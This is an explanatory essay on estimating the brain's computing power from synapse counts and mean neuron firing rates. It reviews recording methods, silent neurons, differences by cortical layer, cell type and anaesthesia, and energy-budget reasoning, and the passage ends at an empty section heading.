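# Average firing rates and sparse activity in estimates of the brain's computing power

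## How firing rates enter an estimate of brain compute

A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how much arithmetic per second would be enough for a computer to perform the tasks that a human brain performs. Its unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format similar to scientific notation. The most common method multiplies the number of synapses in the brain, the junctions at which one nerve cell acts on another, by the average rate at which nerve cells fire. Estimates of the number of synapses mostly agree to within a factor of ten. The average firing rate is much less settled, and published estimates have used values from about 0.1 to 200 firings per second.

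People who forecast AI progress care about this estimate because the brain is the only known system that can do everything a human mind can do. Early forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when affordable computers would match the brain in raw operations. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gathered the evidence for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to inform forecasts of when developers could afford to train systems with human-level abilities. Others use the estimate to judge how inefficient today's algorithms are, sometimes after multiplying it by the number of seconds a person spends learning. A thousandfold error in the firing rate would make each of these comparisons wrong by the same factor.

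An amount of compute that is enough to do what the brain does may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a cleverer design might need fewer. Brains also do no floating-point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so any figure in FLOP/s is a conversion that depends on what the estimator chooses to count.

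### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon splits into many branches, each ending a tiny gap away from another cell, usually at one of its dendrites. This meeting point is called a synapse.

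Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Signals from other neurons raise or lower this voltage slightly. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps for about a thousandth of a second. This pulse is called a spike, and a neuron "fires" when it produces one. On the standard account, a spike is all-or-nothing, with no half-spikes or double-spikes.

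The spike runs down the axon into every branch. At each synapse it lets calcium into the axon's tip, and the calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and slightly raise or lower its voltage, depending on the synapse. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of the change in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights differ between synapses, and they change with experience, which is one of the main ways brains learn.

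This anatomy explains why estimators count synaptic events, each of which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. A spike is the same pulse all along the axon, but it has a separate effect at each of thousands of synapses, and each synapse has its own weight. A computer that imitates the network can register the spike once but must apply each weight individually. Similarly, each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by stored weights and adds up the products, and this work accounts for most of the network's FLOPs. Synapses also outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

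### The formula

The estimate is a product of three numbers:

**FLOP/s = number of synapses × mean firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event**

The mean firing rate is the average number of spikes per neuron per second, in hertz (Hz), across all neurons and over time. Multiplying it by the number of synapses gives synaptic events per second, and multiplying that by the number of arithmetic operations per event gives operations per second.

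A brain with 100 trillion synapses (1e14, where the digits after the "e" give the power of ten) and a mean firing rate of 1 Hz has 1e14 synaptic events per second. At 1 FLOP per event, the estimate is 1e14 FLOP/s. A mean rate of 0.1 Hz lowers the estimate to 1e13 FLOP/s, and a rate of 100 Hz raises it to 1e16. These last two estimates differ by three orders of magnitude, although the anatomy and the arithmetic at each synapse are the same in both.

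The formula multiplies its terms, so their uncertainties add when measured in orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's ranges span one order of magnitude for the number of synapses (1e14 to 1e15), one for the firing rate (0.1 to 1 Hz) and two for the FLOP per event (1 to 100). The resulting estimate spans four orders of magnitude, from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

Multiplying the total number of synapses by the mean firing rate also assumes that well-connected neurons fire neither more nor less than the rest. Each synapse receives an event whenever the neuron on its sending side fires, so the exact total is a sum over neurons of each neuron's rate times the number of synapses on its axon. Suppose a brain had two neurons, one that fires at 0.1 Hz and has 1,000 outgoing synapses, and one that fires at 1 Hz and has 9,000. The true total is 9,100 events per second, but the formula, with a mean rate of 0.55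 Hz, gives 5,500. Real neurons differ far more in how many connections they have. A granule cell in the cerebellum, the most numerous type in the brain, has only a handful of synapses, according to *Scale of the Human Brain*, a survey page from the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts. A single Purkinje cell in the same region can receive up to 200,000. Estimators generally ignore this source of error, since a factor of two or so is small compared with the other errors in the estimate.

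### How many synapses

Nobody has counted the synapses of a whole human brain. The usual range of 1e14 to 1e15 corresponds to about 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The number of neurons is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the familiar 86 billion to a study of four male brains, which shows only that the average lies between about 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on five brains of elderly women and obtained data that put the average between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for estimates of brain compute, because 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of 1.6, while the range for synapses per neuron spans a factor of ten.

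Synapse counts are better for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up about 80 percent of the human brain's volume. AI Impacts multiplies 20 billion neocortical neurons by an average of 7,000 synapses each to get 1.4e14 synapses. Tang and colleagues (2001), quoted in AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans*, found a similar average of 1.64e14 in five young male brains. To estimate the total for the whole brain, AI Impacts assumes that the neocortex's share of synapses lies between its share of the volume and its share of the energy use, which is about 44 percent. Scaling up by the resulting factor of 1.3 to 2.3 gives 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses. This assumption is the weak step, because AI Impacts knew of no convincing measurements of synaptic density outside the cortex. Still, the calculation supports the lower half of the usual range.

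### How much arithmetic per event

A synaptic event takes 1 FLOP to reproduce if all that matters is how much it changes the receiving neuron's voltage, because a computer can add the synaptic weight to a running total. No multiplication is needed, since a spike either arrives or does not and the weight is never scaled. Artificial networks use two FLOPs per connection, a multiplication and an addition, but their inputs are graded numbers that people often liken to firing rates. A neuron needs several spikes to express a rate, so Carlsmith takes the analogy to suggest fewer than two FLOPs per spike. Carlsmith also guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for the additions, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

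The main details this leaves out are timing and randomness. The channels that a neurotransmitter opens take some milliseconds to open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOPs per synaptic event to model this. Neurotransmitter release is also random, and at some synapses most arriving spikes release none. Carlsmith sets the upper value at 100 FLOPs to cover Sarpeshkar's figure with a margin. Experts disagree on how much of this detail affects what the brain can do. Two whom Carlsmith consulted thought that a model could summarise the channel dynamics with little computation or omit them, while another considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in complicated ways. In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) equates a synaptic event with one multiplication to compare brains with AI chips, but concedes that this is reductive.

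The formula also leaves out the processing that determines when each neuron fires. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, or the same 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s across 1e11 neurons. Learning and slower chemical signalling may add more. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 1e15 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain. It places a count of spikes crossing synapses at the low end and attributes the higher figures to processing in the dendrites and to the slower signals. The formula also counts no computation at a synapse when no spike arrives, whereas some brain simulations do.

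### Peak rates, recorded rates and the mean

The remaining factor is the firing rate. Estimates go wrong here in a way they rarely do with synapses, because "the firing rate of a neuron" can mean three different quantities.

One is the peak rate, the fastest a neuron can fire under strong input. After each spike, a neuron cannot fire again for one or two milliseconds, and for a few milliseconds more it fires only if the input is unusually strong. This refractory period limits most neurons to a maximum of roughly 250 to 1,000 Hz. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016), in *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, measured how close real cells come to this limit. They took slices of living cortex that surgeons had removed from 24 patients, most of them with epilepsy, and injected increasingly strong half-second pulses of current into single cells until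 the spikes began to collapse. The 92 human cells reached an average of 338 Hz over a pulse, or 453 Hz when the rate is calculated from the shortest gap between two spikes. All 92 were fast-spiking inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of their neighbours and are distinguished from other neurons by their speed.

*High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, which also used brain slices from epilepsy patients, found that pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, followed electrical pulses reliably at 20 Hz. When the pulses came at 50 or 100 Hz, the pyramidal neurons' firing fell back to about its level at 20 Hz, while fast-spiking cells fired throughout. The claim that "neurons fire at hundreds of hertz" is therefore true of only a minority of neurons, even for peak rates.

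A neuron's peak firing rate is also almost no guide to its average rate. A neuron that fires at 300 Hz for a tenth of a second, once a minute, produces 30 spikes per minute, or 0.5 Hz on average. For a brain made up of such neurons, with 1e14 synapses and 1 FLOP per synaptic event, the estimate would be 5e13 FLOP/s using the mean rate and 3e16 FLOP/s using the peak rate, which is 600 times too high.

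The second quantity is the typical rate of recorded neurons, which is the average over cells whose spikes an electrode detected and an experimenter kept for analysis. It is the more tempting substitute because it is a real average from living brains. Carlsmith reads such recordings as showing that neurons usually fire at between 0.01 and 10 Hz. Some groups of cells average more. AI Impacts cites recordings made while animals watched video of natural scenes, in which cells averaged about 4 Hz in anaesthetised cats and 18 Hz in awake macaques. Those averages cover only cells that responded to visual stimuli, and only while the animals had something to see. Both restrictions are sensible for research on vision, but they raise the average.

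The formula needs the third quantity, the mean over all neurons, including those that hardly ever fire, and over the whole period in question, because only this mean gives the total number of spikes per second when multiplied by the number of neurons. If a tenth of the neurons in a region fire at 5 Hz and the rest at 0.05 Hz, the mean is about 0.55 Hz. An electrode that detects only the active tenth would yield 5 Hz, and a compute estimate based on that rate would be about nine times too high.

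For the human brain, AI Impacts' best guess at the mean firing rate is 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1 to 1 Hz is based mainly on how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support, though the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10 Hz. Direct measurement cannot yet settle which estimate is right. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method has recorded single spikes from more than 90 percent of a brain's neurons at once in any animal. Every estimate of the mean is therefore inferred from a sample of neurons or from the brain's energy supply.

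## Measuring firing rates, and the neurons that recordings miss

The hardest part of measuring a mean firing rate is knowing how many neurons to divide by, because the most common recording methods detect a neuron only when it fires. In this literature, a silent neuron is a living neuron that fires so rarely, or to so few stimuli, that ordinary recordings miss it. If 90 percent of neurons are silent, the recorded mean is about ten times too high, but if 15 percent are silent, it is only slightly too high, and the error is trivial compared with the others in an estimate of the brain's computing power.

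### Extracellular electrodes and spike sorting

Most published firing rates come from extracellular electrodes, which are fine wires or silicon probes that sit in the tissue between neurons. When a neuron fires, ions crossing its membrane briefly change the voltage in the surrounding fluid, and a nearby electrode picks up the change. The signal fades quickly with distance. Neto, Lopes and colleagues (2016), in *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, measured this in the cortex of anaesthetised rats. They placed a glass pipette against a single neuron to detect exactly when it fired, and put a silicon probe with 32 or 128 recording sites close by. They repeated this for 23 neurons within 200 micrometres of the probe. Only those within about 50 micrometres produced large spikes on the probe.

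One electrode picks up spikes from many neurons, so experimenters have to work out which neuron produced each spike, a step called spike sorting. Software groups the spikes by shape, since a neuron at a fixed distance from the electrode produces nearly the same shape every time. A group that is clearly distinct from the rest counts as one isolated neuron. The software needs many examples of a shape to form a group, so the spikes of a neuron that fires a handful of times in an hour usually remain unsorted, and a neuron that never fires goes undetected. The average firing rate leaves out both kinds of neuron, which makes it too high.

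Older recordings had a worse problem, because their averages cover neurons that were chosen for being active. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, describe how experimenters used to push a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex in search of spikes, and tended to settle on cells that were firing vigorously. They add that the need to search suggests fast-firing cells are uncommon, since the electrode's tip has hundreds of neurons within range.

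Researchers insert modern silicon probes without targeting particular neurons, and the probes record whichever neurons are nearby. The best known is Neuropixels, which has hundreds of recording sites along a thin shank. Its bias is smaller but remains. According to Levenstein and Okun, an anatomical estimate of the number of neurons within range suggests that Neuropixels probes should isolate about twice as many as they do. The probes also pick up background spikes that the software cannot assign to any one neuron. There are typically 20 to 50 percent as many of these as there are assigned spikes.

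These figures allow a rough correction. Suppose 100 isolated neurons fire 500 spikes per second in total, a mean of 5 Hz. Adding the 100 missing neurons and the 100 to 250 unassigned spikes per second gives 600 to 750 spikes per second from 200 neurons, or 3 to 3.75 Hz. The recorded mean is then 1.3 to 1.7 times the corrected mean. If the missing neurons never fired, it would be twice the corrected mean. On these numbers, and if the anatomical estimate is right, the bias of a modern probe is well under a factor of ten.

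Newer datasets are much larger. The International Brain Laboratory has used Neuropixels probes to map activity across the whole mouse brain, and since 2022 several teams have used the probes in patients during brain surgery. Both kinds of recording depend on spike sorting, so the average firing rate of the neurons they isolate still leaves out silent neurons, however many cells it covers.

### The counting argument

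The argument that a large majority of neurons are silent starts from the neurons that spike sorting fails to find. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* gives the usual figures. Simultaneous recordings from inside and outside single neurons in the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed that an electrode can detect a neuron up to 50 micrometres from its cell body. A sphere with that radius contains about 100 neurons, but experimenters who use a single recording channel generally report fewer than ten, so more than 90 are missing. If the electrode would have detected them when they fired, they must have been silent during the recording.

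Levenstein and Okun credit Shoham and colleagues with suggesting that over 90 percent of cortical neurons are silent and form an unobservable "dark matter" of the brain. The estimate comes from the visual cortex of cats, where silicon probes with 54 recording sites isolated about 100 neurons at once. If those 100 were less than a tenth of the neurons in range, there must have been more than 1,000 in range.

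Researchers estimate the number of these neurons by subtracting the observed count from the expected count, without directly observing that the neurons are silent. The expected count depends strongly on the electrode's assumed range, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If the range were 35 micrometres instead of 50, the sphere in the hippocampal example would hold about 34 neurons, and ten isolated neurons would leave about 70 percent missing instead of 90.

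Recordings can also miss neurons for reasons unrelated to how often they fire. The body of the probe may electrically insulate the recording sites from some nearby cells. Inserting a probe also injures tissue, and *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* lists several ways this could hide neurons. For example, torn membranes from ruptured cells could coat the electrode. *Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* found only 18 percent fewer neurons per unit of volume around carbon fibres that had stayed in rats' brains for a long period, which is too small a loss to explain why nine neurons in ten are missing. But the fibres were less than 7 micrometres thick, and silicon probes are much thicker. The surviving neurons were also stretched, and counting them does not show whether they still fired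 normally.

Segev, Goodhouse and colleagues (2004), in *Recording spikes from a large fraction of the ganglion cells*, used a dense array of electrodes to record from all or nearly all of the ganglion cells, the neurons that send the eye's output to the brain, in a patch of retina. Spike sorting can therefore find almost every neuron in some tissue. This suggests that recordings miss cortical neurons because those neurons are quiet, but injury could also explain the difference, since experimenters drive a probe through the cortex but lay a retina flat against the array, which avoids most of the injury.

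The argument is weakest where it assumes that neurons the software did not isolate are silent. A neuron that fires once every ten seconds may produce too few spikes for the software to recognise them as a group, even though they are in the recording. Levenstein and Okun think that this accounts for most of the missing cells. A Neuropixels recording contains enough unassigned spikes to account for the missing half of the neurons, if those neurons fire about as slowly as the slower half of the isolated ones. They conclude that the dark matter problem is "a non-problem". To test this, experimenters need a way to find neurons that does not depend on their spikes.

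### Pipettes that find neurons by touch

In a juxtacellular, or cell-attached, recording, the experimenter lowers a glass pipette with a tip a few thousandths of a millimetre wide through the tissue and sends small voltage pulses through the pipette. The electrical resistance rises when the tip meets a cell membrane, so the experimenter can detect a neuron that never fires and count its firing rate as zero. The pipette touches only one cell at a time, so the recorded spikes don't need to be sorted by neuron. Samples are small because each neuron has to be approached separately.

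*Neural Activity in Barrel Cortex Underlying Vibrissa-Based Object Localization in Mice* (O'Connor, Peron and colleagues, 2010) used this method during a task. O'Connor had been a co-author of Shoham's on the counting argument. The mice had to use their whiskers to tell whether a small pole was in a target position, and lick a spout if it was. As they did this, the team recorded from 106 neurons, one at a time, across all layers of the barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. Only 14 of the neurons (13 percent) were silent, meaning they fired spontaneously at less than 0.0083 Hz, or one spike in two minutes. The mean rate was 7.4 Hz across all 106 neurons and 8.5 Hz without the silent ones.

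This is the best evidence against very low firing rates in the barrel cortex. Even with silent neurons included, the average is several times higher than the 0.1 to 1 Hz that Carlsmith uses for the human brain. The task does not seem to explain the higher rate, because the average did not change significantly when the mice were not performing. Leaving out the silent neurons raised the mean by only 15 percent, which shows that they have little effect on the average once a method detects the slow-firing ones.

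A sample of about 100 neurons gives only a rough estimate of the mean firing rate. Rates in the barrel cortex ranged from zero to about 60 Hz, and their spread implies a standard error of about 1.2 Hz. Smaller samples are less reliable. With the 41 neurons recorded in the upper layers, a single cell firing at 40 Hz adds about 1 Hz to the mean. The median there was 0.18 Hz, but the mean was 3.04 Hz, 17 times higher, because a few fast cells fire most of the spikes. Using the median to estimate the number of synaptic events would give a figure more than ten times too low.

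In some other parts of the brain, most neurons are silent. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports juxtacellular recordings from the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, in rats exploring a maze or an open arena. Of 190 recordings in the granule cell layer, 163 were from silent neurons. These cells were able to fire, since they spiked readily when the experimenters injected current. The silent share is therefore about 86 percent in one region and 13 percent in another, so no single correction works for the whole brain.

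In a whole-cell recording, the experimenter breaks the patch of membrane under the pipette, connecting the inside of the pipette with the inside of the cell. This reveals voltage changes too small to trigger a spike. It also mixes the pipette's solution with the cell's contents, which might change how the cell fires. Waters and Helmchen, in *Background Synaptic Activity Is Sparse in Neocortex*, argue that this is not a major problem, because juxtacellular recordings, which leave the membrane intact, also show low firing rates.

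Experimenters can also choose cells by sight. In *Membrane potential dynamics of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in mouse barrel cortex* (2023), Kiritani, Pala and colleagues used mice in which one class of neuron glowed under a microscope, and steered the pipette to a cell they could see. This avoids the bias towards active neurons and identifies each cell's type. But deep neurons are hard to see, so the sample over-represents neurons near the surface of the cortex.

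### Calcium imaging

Calcium imaging shows every neuron in view and records many at once. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so experimenters give the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and film the flashes through a microscope. A neuron that never flashes is still visible, so the experimenter knows how many neurons the average covers.

Flashes are hard to convert into spike counts. O'Connor and colleagues filmed 108 to 177 neurons in each mouse during the same pole task, using a protein that flashed detectably only when a neuron fired at least three spikes in half a second. In very active neurons the glow levelled off, so further spikes made no difference. The most active neurons produced 0.12 flashes per second, whereas pipette recordings from the same layers had given a mean of 3 spikes per second. Counting each flash as one spike would therefore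 have underestimated the mean by a factor of at least 25.

This kind of imaging therefore makes firing rates look too low and the share of silent neurons too high, which is the opposite of the bias from spike sorting. The microscope also reaches only the upper part of the cortex, where neurons fire least. Newer indicator proteins are more sensitive, but Levenstein and Okun wrote in 2022 that the indicators in use still could not resolve single spikes. They expected improved indicators to settle the dark matter question over the following decade.

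### Are most neurons permanently silent?

The neuroscientist Saak Ovsepian claims that most neurons in an intact brain never fire, which is a stronger claim than the counting argument supports. He suggests that these neurons belong to circuits that were useful to distant ancestors but are now silenced by inhibition. On this view, natural selection would not remove the circuits because they have no effect on behaviour.

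Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous science blogger at *Discover* magazine, objects in *Silent Neurons* that the experiments Ovsepian cites used very few stimuli. If each sound activates two or three neurons out of twelve, five may not respond to any of the first few sounds, even though other sounds would activate them. No one has played a rat every sound it can hear. Barth and Poulet (2012) likewise write in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex*, a review of recordings from sensory areas, that a neuron will look unresponsive if the stimulus does not suit it. Neuroskeptic concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that the cells are absolutely silent.

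Ovsepian also concludes more from some of the evidence than it supports. He cites the auditory cortex of rats, where fewer than 10 percent of neurons responded to sounds, but a neuron that does not respond to a sound may still fire at other times. Levenstein and Okun describe the same recordings, made with pipettes, as showing that most of the neurons had low firing rates. A low rate does not make a neuron useless either. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, describes rodent experiments in which some of the cells that fired least during a task may have mattered most for doing it correctly.

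Much of this dispute makes little difference to the mean firing rate, because a neuron that fires once a day and a neuron that never fires both add practically nothing to the total number of spikes. The number of such neurons does affect the mean, since each one counts in the denominator. The pipette recordings from the barrel cortex put their share far below half.

### Rates by layer, cell type and state

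The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. In a sensory area, layer 4 is the main target of signals from the sense organs. Barth and Poulet found the highest firing rates in layer 4 and the layers beneath it. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 receive plenty of input, and their voltage fluctuates strongly, but they seldom reach the threshold for a spike. O'Connor and colleagues measured mean rates of 3 Hz in layers 2 and 3 and about 12 Hz in layers 4 and 5, and 11 of their 14 silent neurons were in layers 2 and 3. In the auditory cortex, too, the excitatory neurons of layers 2 and 3 fire very sparsely, while large layer 5 cells and fast-spiking inhibitory cells fire more, according to *Laminar-dependent effects of cortical state on auditory cortical spontaneous activity*.

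A neuron's type affects its firing rate at least as much as its layer does. Kiritani and colleagues recorded from mice that were awake but not moving their whiskers, and found that excitatory neurons averaged 1.7 Hz. They also recorded from three classes of inhibitory neuron, each named after a molecule the cells make. Parvalbumin (PV) cells, the fast-spiking cells described in the previous section, averaged 27.3 Hz, vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) cells 10.2 Hz, and somatostatin (SST) cells 6.5 Hz. Inhibitory neurons are a minority, but they fire fast enough to raise the mean substantially. If they made up 15 percent of the neurons and averaged 15 Hz, roughly the unweighted average of the three classes, they would fire more spikes than all the excitatory neurons combined. The overall mean would be about 3.7 Hz, more than twice the excitatory rate, and a compute estimate based on the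 excitatory rate alone would be too low by the same factor.

Anaesthesia lowers firing rates considerably. Waters and Helmchen recorded 29 excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of rats under the anaesthetic urethane. The neurons averaged 0.089 Hz, and none exceeded 0.4 Hz. *Response Adaptation in Barrel Cortical Neurons Facilitates Stimulus Detection* found a rate about 11 times as high, 1.0 Hz, in the upper layers of mice under urethane. The difference in species may explain part of the gap, but the mouse figure also leaves out the quietest cells, because it covers only neurons that responded to whisker stimulation.

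Being awake and active does not raise every neuron's firing rate. De Kock and Sakmann report in *Spiking in primary somatosensory cortex during natural whisking in awake head-restrained rats* that when the rats moved their whiskers freely, firing increased in only a subset of cells, most of them in the upper part of layer 5.

Almost all measurements of human firing rates come from extracellular electrodes in patients. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, which collects these recordings to compare them with lab-grown tissue, gives typical averages of 0.1 to 1.4 Hz for the human cortex, although some studies report 4 to 7 Hz. It attributes the spread mainly to differences in how teams detect and sort spikes. The choice of software and settings may therefore change the reported human mean more than tenfold. In layers 2 and 3 of the temporal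 lobe during sleep, excitatory neurons averaged about 0.3 Hz and inhibitory neurons about 2 Hz. The anaesthetic propofol reduced cortical rates by more than 80 percent. Sleep has a smaller effect, and one study found no significant difference in cortical rates between sleep and waking.

The table compares these averages. For layer 6 in the mice doing the pole task, it lists 3.3 Hz instead of the 2.30 Hz that O'Connor and colleagues print, because their other figures imply 3.3 Hz.

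| Source | Method and species | State | Neurons | Mean rate (Hz) | Silent neurons included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Connor and colleagues | Juxtacellular, mouse | Awake, in a task | Layers 2/3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| | | | Layer 4 | 12.0 | Yes |
| | | | Layer 5 | 11.9 | Yes |
| | | | Layer 6 | 3.3 | Yes |
| | | | All layers | 7.4 | Yes |
| Kiritani and colleagues | Whole-cell, mouse | Awake, at rest | Excitatory | 1.7 | Yes |
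| | | | Inhibitory: PV, VIP, SST | 27.3, 10.2, 6.5 | Yes |
| Waters and Helmchen | Whole-cell, rat | Urethane | Excitatory, layers 2/3 | 0.09 | Yes |
| *Response Adaptation in Barrel Cortical Neurons Facilitates Stimulus Detection* | Electrode, mouse | Urethane | Upper layers, layer 4, lower layers | 1.0, 0.9, 1.7 | No |
| *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* | Extracellular, human | Various | Cortex | 0.1 to 1.4, some 4 to 7 | No |
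| | | Asleep | Layers 2/3: excitatory, inhibitory | 0.3, 2 | No |

All the rodent rows come from the barrel cortex. For the upper layers, the highest rodent mean is more than 30 times the lowest, and the studies that reported these two means both chose their cells without regard to spikes. The state of the animals probably explains much of this difference, though the species also differ. It is therefore unsafe to compare rates from different states, or to use a rate from anaesthetised animals to estimate what a waking brain does.

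### Patients, rodents and the healthy human cortex

Neither patients nor rodents represent healthy people well. Most patients with electrodes in their brains have epilepsy, and surgeons place the electrodes where they suspect seizures begin. Diseased tissue may fire more than healthy tissue, but anti-seizure drugs tend to reduce firing, so the net effect is unclear. The recordings also cover few brain areas, and many are from the temporal lobe. Because they rely on spike sorting, they miss silent neurons, so the true mean firing rates in those areas are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

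Rodent recordings avoid the bias towards active neurons, but they aren't from humans and they cover a narrow range of tissue. Experimenters favour the barrel cortex because its anatomy is regular and mice depend on their whiskers. Neurons in a primary sensory area may well fire more than those in the large areas of human cortex involved in planning or language. Rates also vary between regions in the same animal. Levenstein and Okun report higher averages in the sensory thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, than in the cortex. None of the recordings in the table covers the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons.

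Researchers still use these datasets because they lack better ones. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which describes a large computer simulation of rat cortex, takes its reference rates from spike-sorted recordings of anaesthetised rats and makes a second comparison with pipette recordings from awake mice.

The human averages are mostly lower than those from awake mice, even though spike sorting should make them too high. This suggests that human cortical neurons fire less than mouse neurons, which would favour an estimate nearer 1 Hz than 7 Hz. But the comparison mixes methods, states and brain areas.

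### Counting spikes where they arrive

Researchers can also measure the average firing rate by counting the spikes that reach a neuron. If a neuron has 10,000 synapses and receives 5,000 spikes every second, the neurons that feed it fire at an average of 0.5 Hz. This average includes silent neurons, because their synapses are counted even though they deliver no spikes. It also gives more weight to neurons with more synapses, which is right for counting synaptic events.

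Waters and Helmchen made such an estimate for excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the barrel cortex in young rats. Under urethane, these neurons switch every few hundred milliseconds between a Down state, when they receive little input, and an Up state, when bursts of input raise their voltage by about 15 millivolts. Active synapses open channels in the membrane, and current leaks out through them. To measure the leak, Waters and Helmchen injected small pulses of current and recorded how far the voltage moved. The voltage should move less when the membrane is leakier.

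The membrane's voltage moved 10 to 30 percent more in Up states. Some of the neuron's own channels make the membrane less leaky as its voltage rises, and this outweighs the leak added by the synapses. Waters and Helmchen separated the two effects in three ways, including blocking the neuron's own channels with a drug. The leak due to synapses was about a tenth of what several earlier studies had reported. Waters and Helmchen suggest that the neurons in those studies were firing rapidly during the measurements, and that the channels that open during spikes had caused most of the leak.

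They then simulated a neuron with 10,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory synapses and adjusted the input until the simulated voltage matched the recordings. The best match had each excitatory synapse active 0.33 times per second during Up states, and each inhibitory synapse 0.067 times. The paper summarises this as fewer than five inputs per millisecond. Five per millisecond spread over 10,000 synapses would be 0.5 Hz each, so 0.5 Hz is an upper limit. The simulated rates themselves add up to about 3.4 inputs per millisecond. (The paper gives 1.3 inhibitory inputs per millisecond, but 2,000 synapses at 0.067 Hz produce only 0.13.)

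Some spikes release no neurotransmitter, so a synapse is active less often than spikes reach it. Waters and Helmchen assume that 80 percent of spikes cause release, so a synaptic rate of 0.33 Hz corresponds to a spike rate of about 0.4 Hz. The neurons spent about half their time in Up states and received very little input otherwise, so the average over all time is about 0.2 Hz.

The true rate could be higher or lower than this figure. If only 20 percent of spikes succeeded, it would be about 0.8 Hz. On the other hand, the simulation used a synaptic leak of 8 nanosiemens, from one of three ways of measuring it, and the other two gave 2.2 and 3.0. If the number of inputs shrinks in proportion to the leak, the average falls below 0.1 Hz. The simulation also depends on an assumption about how the inputs are spread, because synapses far out on the dendrites have little effect on a recording from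 the cell body. The assumed number of synapses matters less for a compute estimate than for the rate, because the recordings constrain the total number of inputs per second. If the neuron had 5,000 synapses instead of 10,000, each would be active twice as often.

The estimate's largest limitation is that the rats were anaesthetised. It also covers only one type of neuron, and the 0.5 Hz ceiling applies only to active periods. If urethane suppresses firing in rats as strongly as propofol does in people, by more than 80 percent, then 0.2 Hz under urethane corresponds to more than 1 Hz in an awake animal. That is within the range of the human recordings and below the rates measured with pipettes in the barrel cortex of awake mice.

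## What the cortex's energy supply allows

Neuroscientists can also estimate the mean firing rate from energy use, without recording from neurons. Brain scans show how much energy the cortex consumes. Dividing the energy available for spikes by the energy each spike uses gives the total number of spikes, including those of neurons that electrodes miss. However, nobody has measured either number directly in people, and published results for the human cortex run from 0.16 Hz to an upper limit of 9.6 Hz. Some widely used energy budgets assume the firing rate, so they provide no evidence about it.

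### Why a spike costs energy

During a spike, ions flow without the cell supplying energy, because they move from where they are concentrated to where they are scarce. The cell uses energy afterwards, when pumps in its membrane move them back. The main pump pushes out three sodium ions and brings in two potassium ions for each molecule of adenosine triphosphate (ATP) it uses. ATP powers most of the work in a cell, and cells make about 30 molecules of it from each molecule of glucose.

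*Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* gives three reasons why the pumps must move so many ions. A spike usually changes the membrane's voltage by more than 50 millivolts. It also spreads along the axon, its branches and the dendrites, which together have a large area of membrane to charge. Finally, potassium starts to leave the neuron while sodium is still entering. The two flows partly cancel, so more sodium has to enter to produce the same change in voltage.

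Each spike also uses energy at the synapses it reaches, because the receiving neuron's pumps must remove the ions that neurotransmitter lets in. Nearby cells called glia take up the used neurotransmitter and return it for recycling, which uses more ATP.

Even a neuron that never fires uses energy. Ions leak slowly through its membrane, and its pumps run constantly to maintain the resting potential, the voltage across the membrane when the cell is not firing. The cell also uses energy to replace its proteins, fats and internal scaffolding, which physiologists call housekeeping. Estimating the firing rate from the energy supply requires subtracting both uses from the total.

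### The rodent budget and its assumed rate

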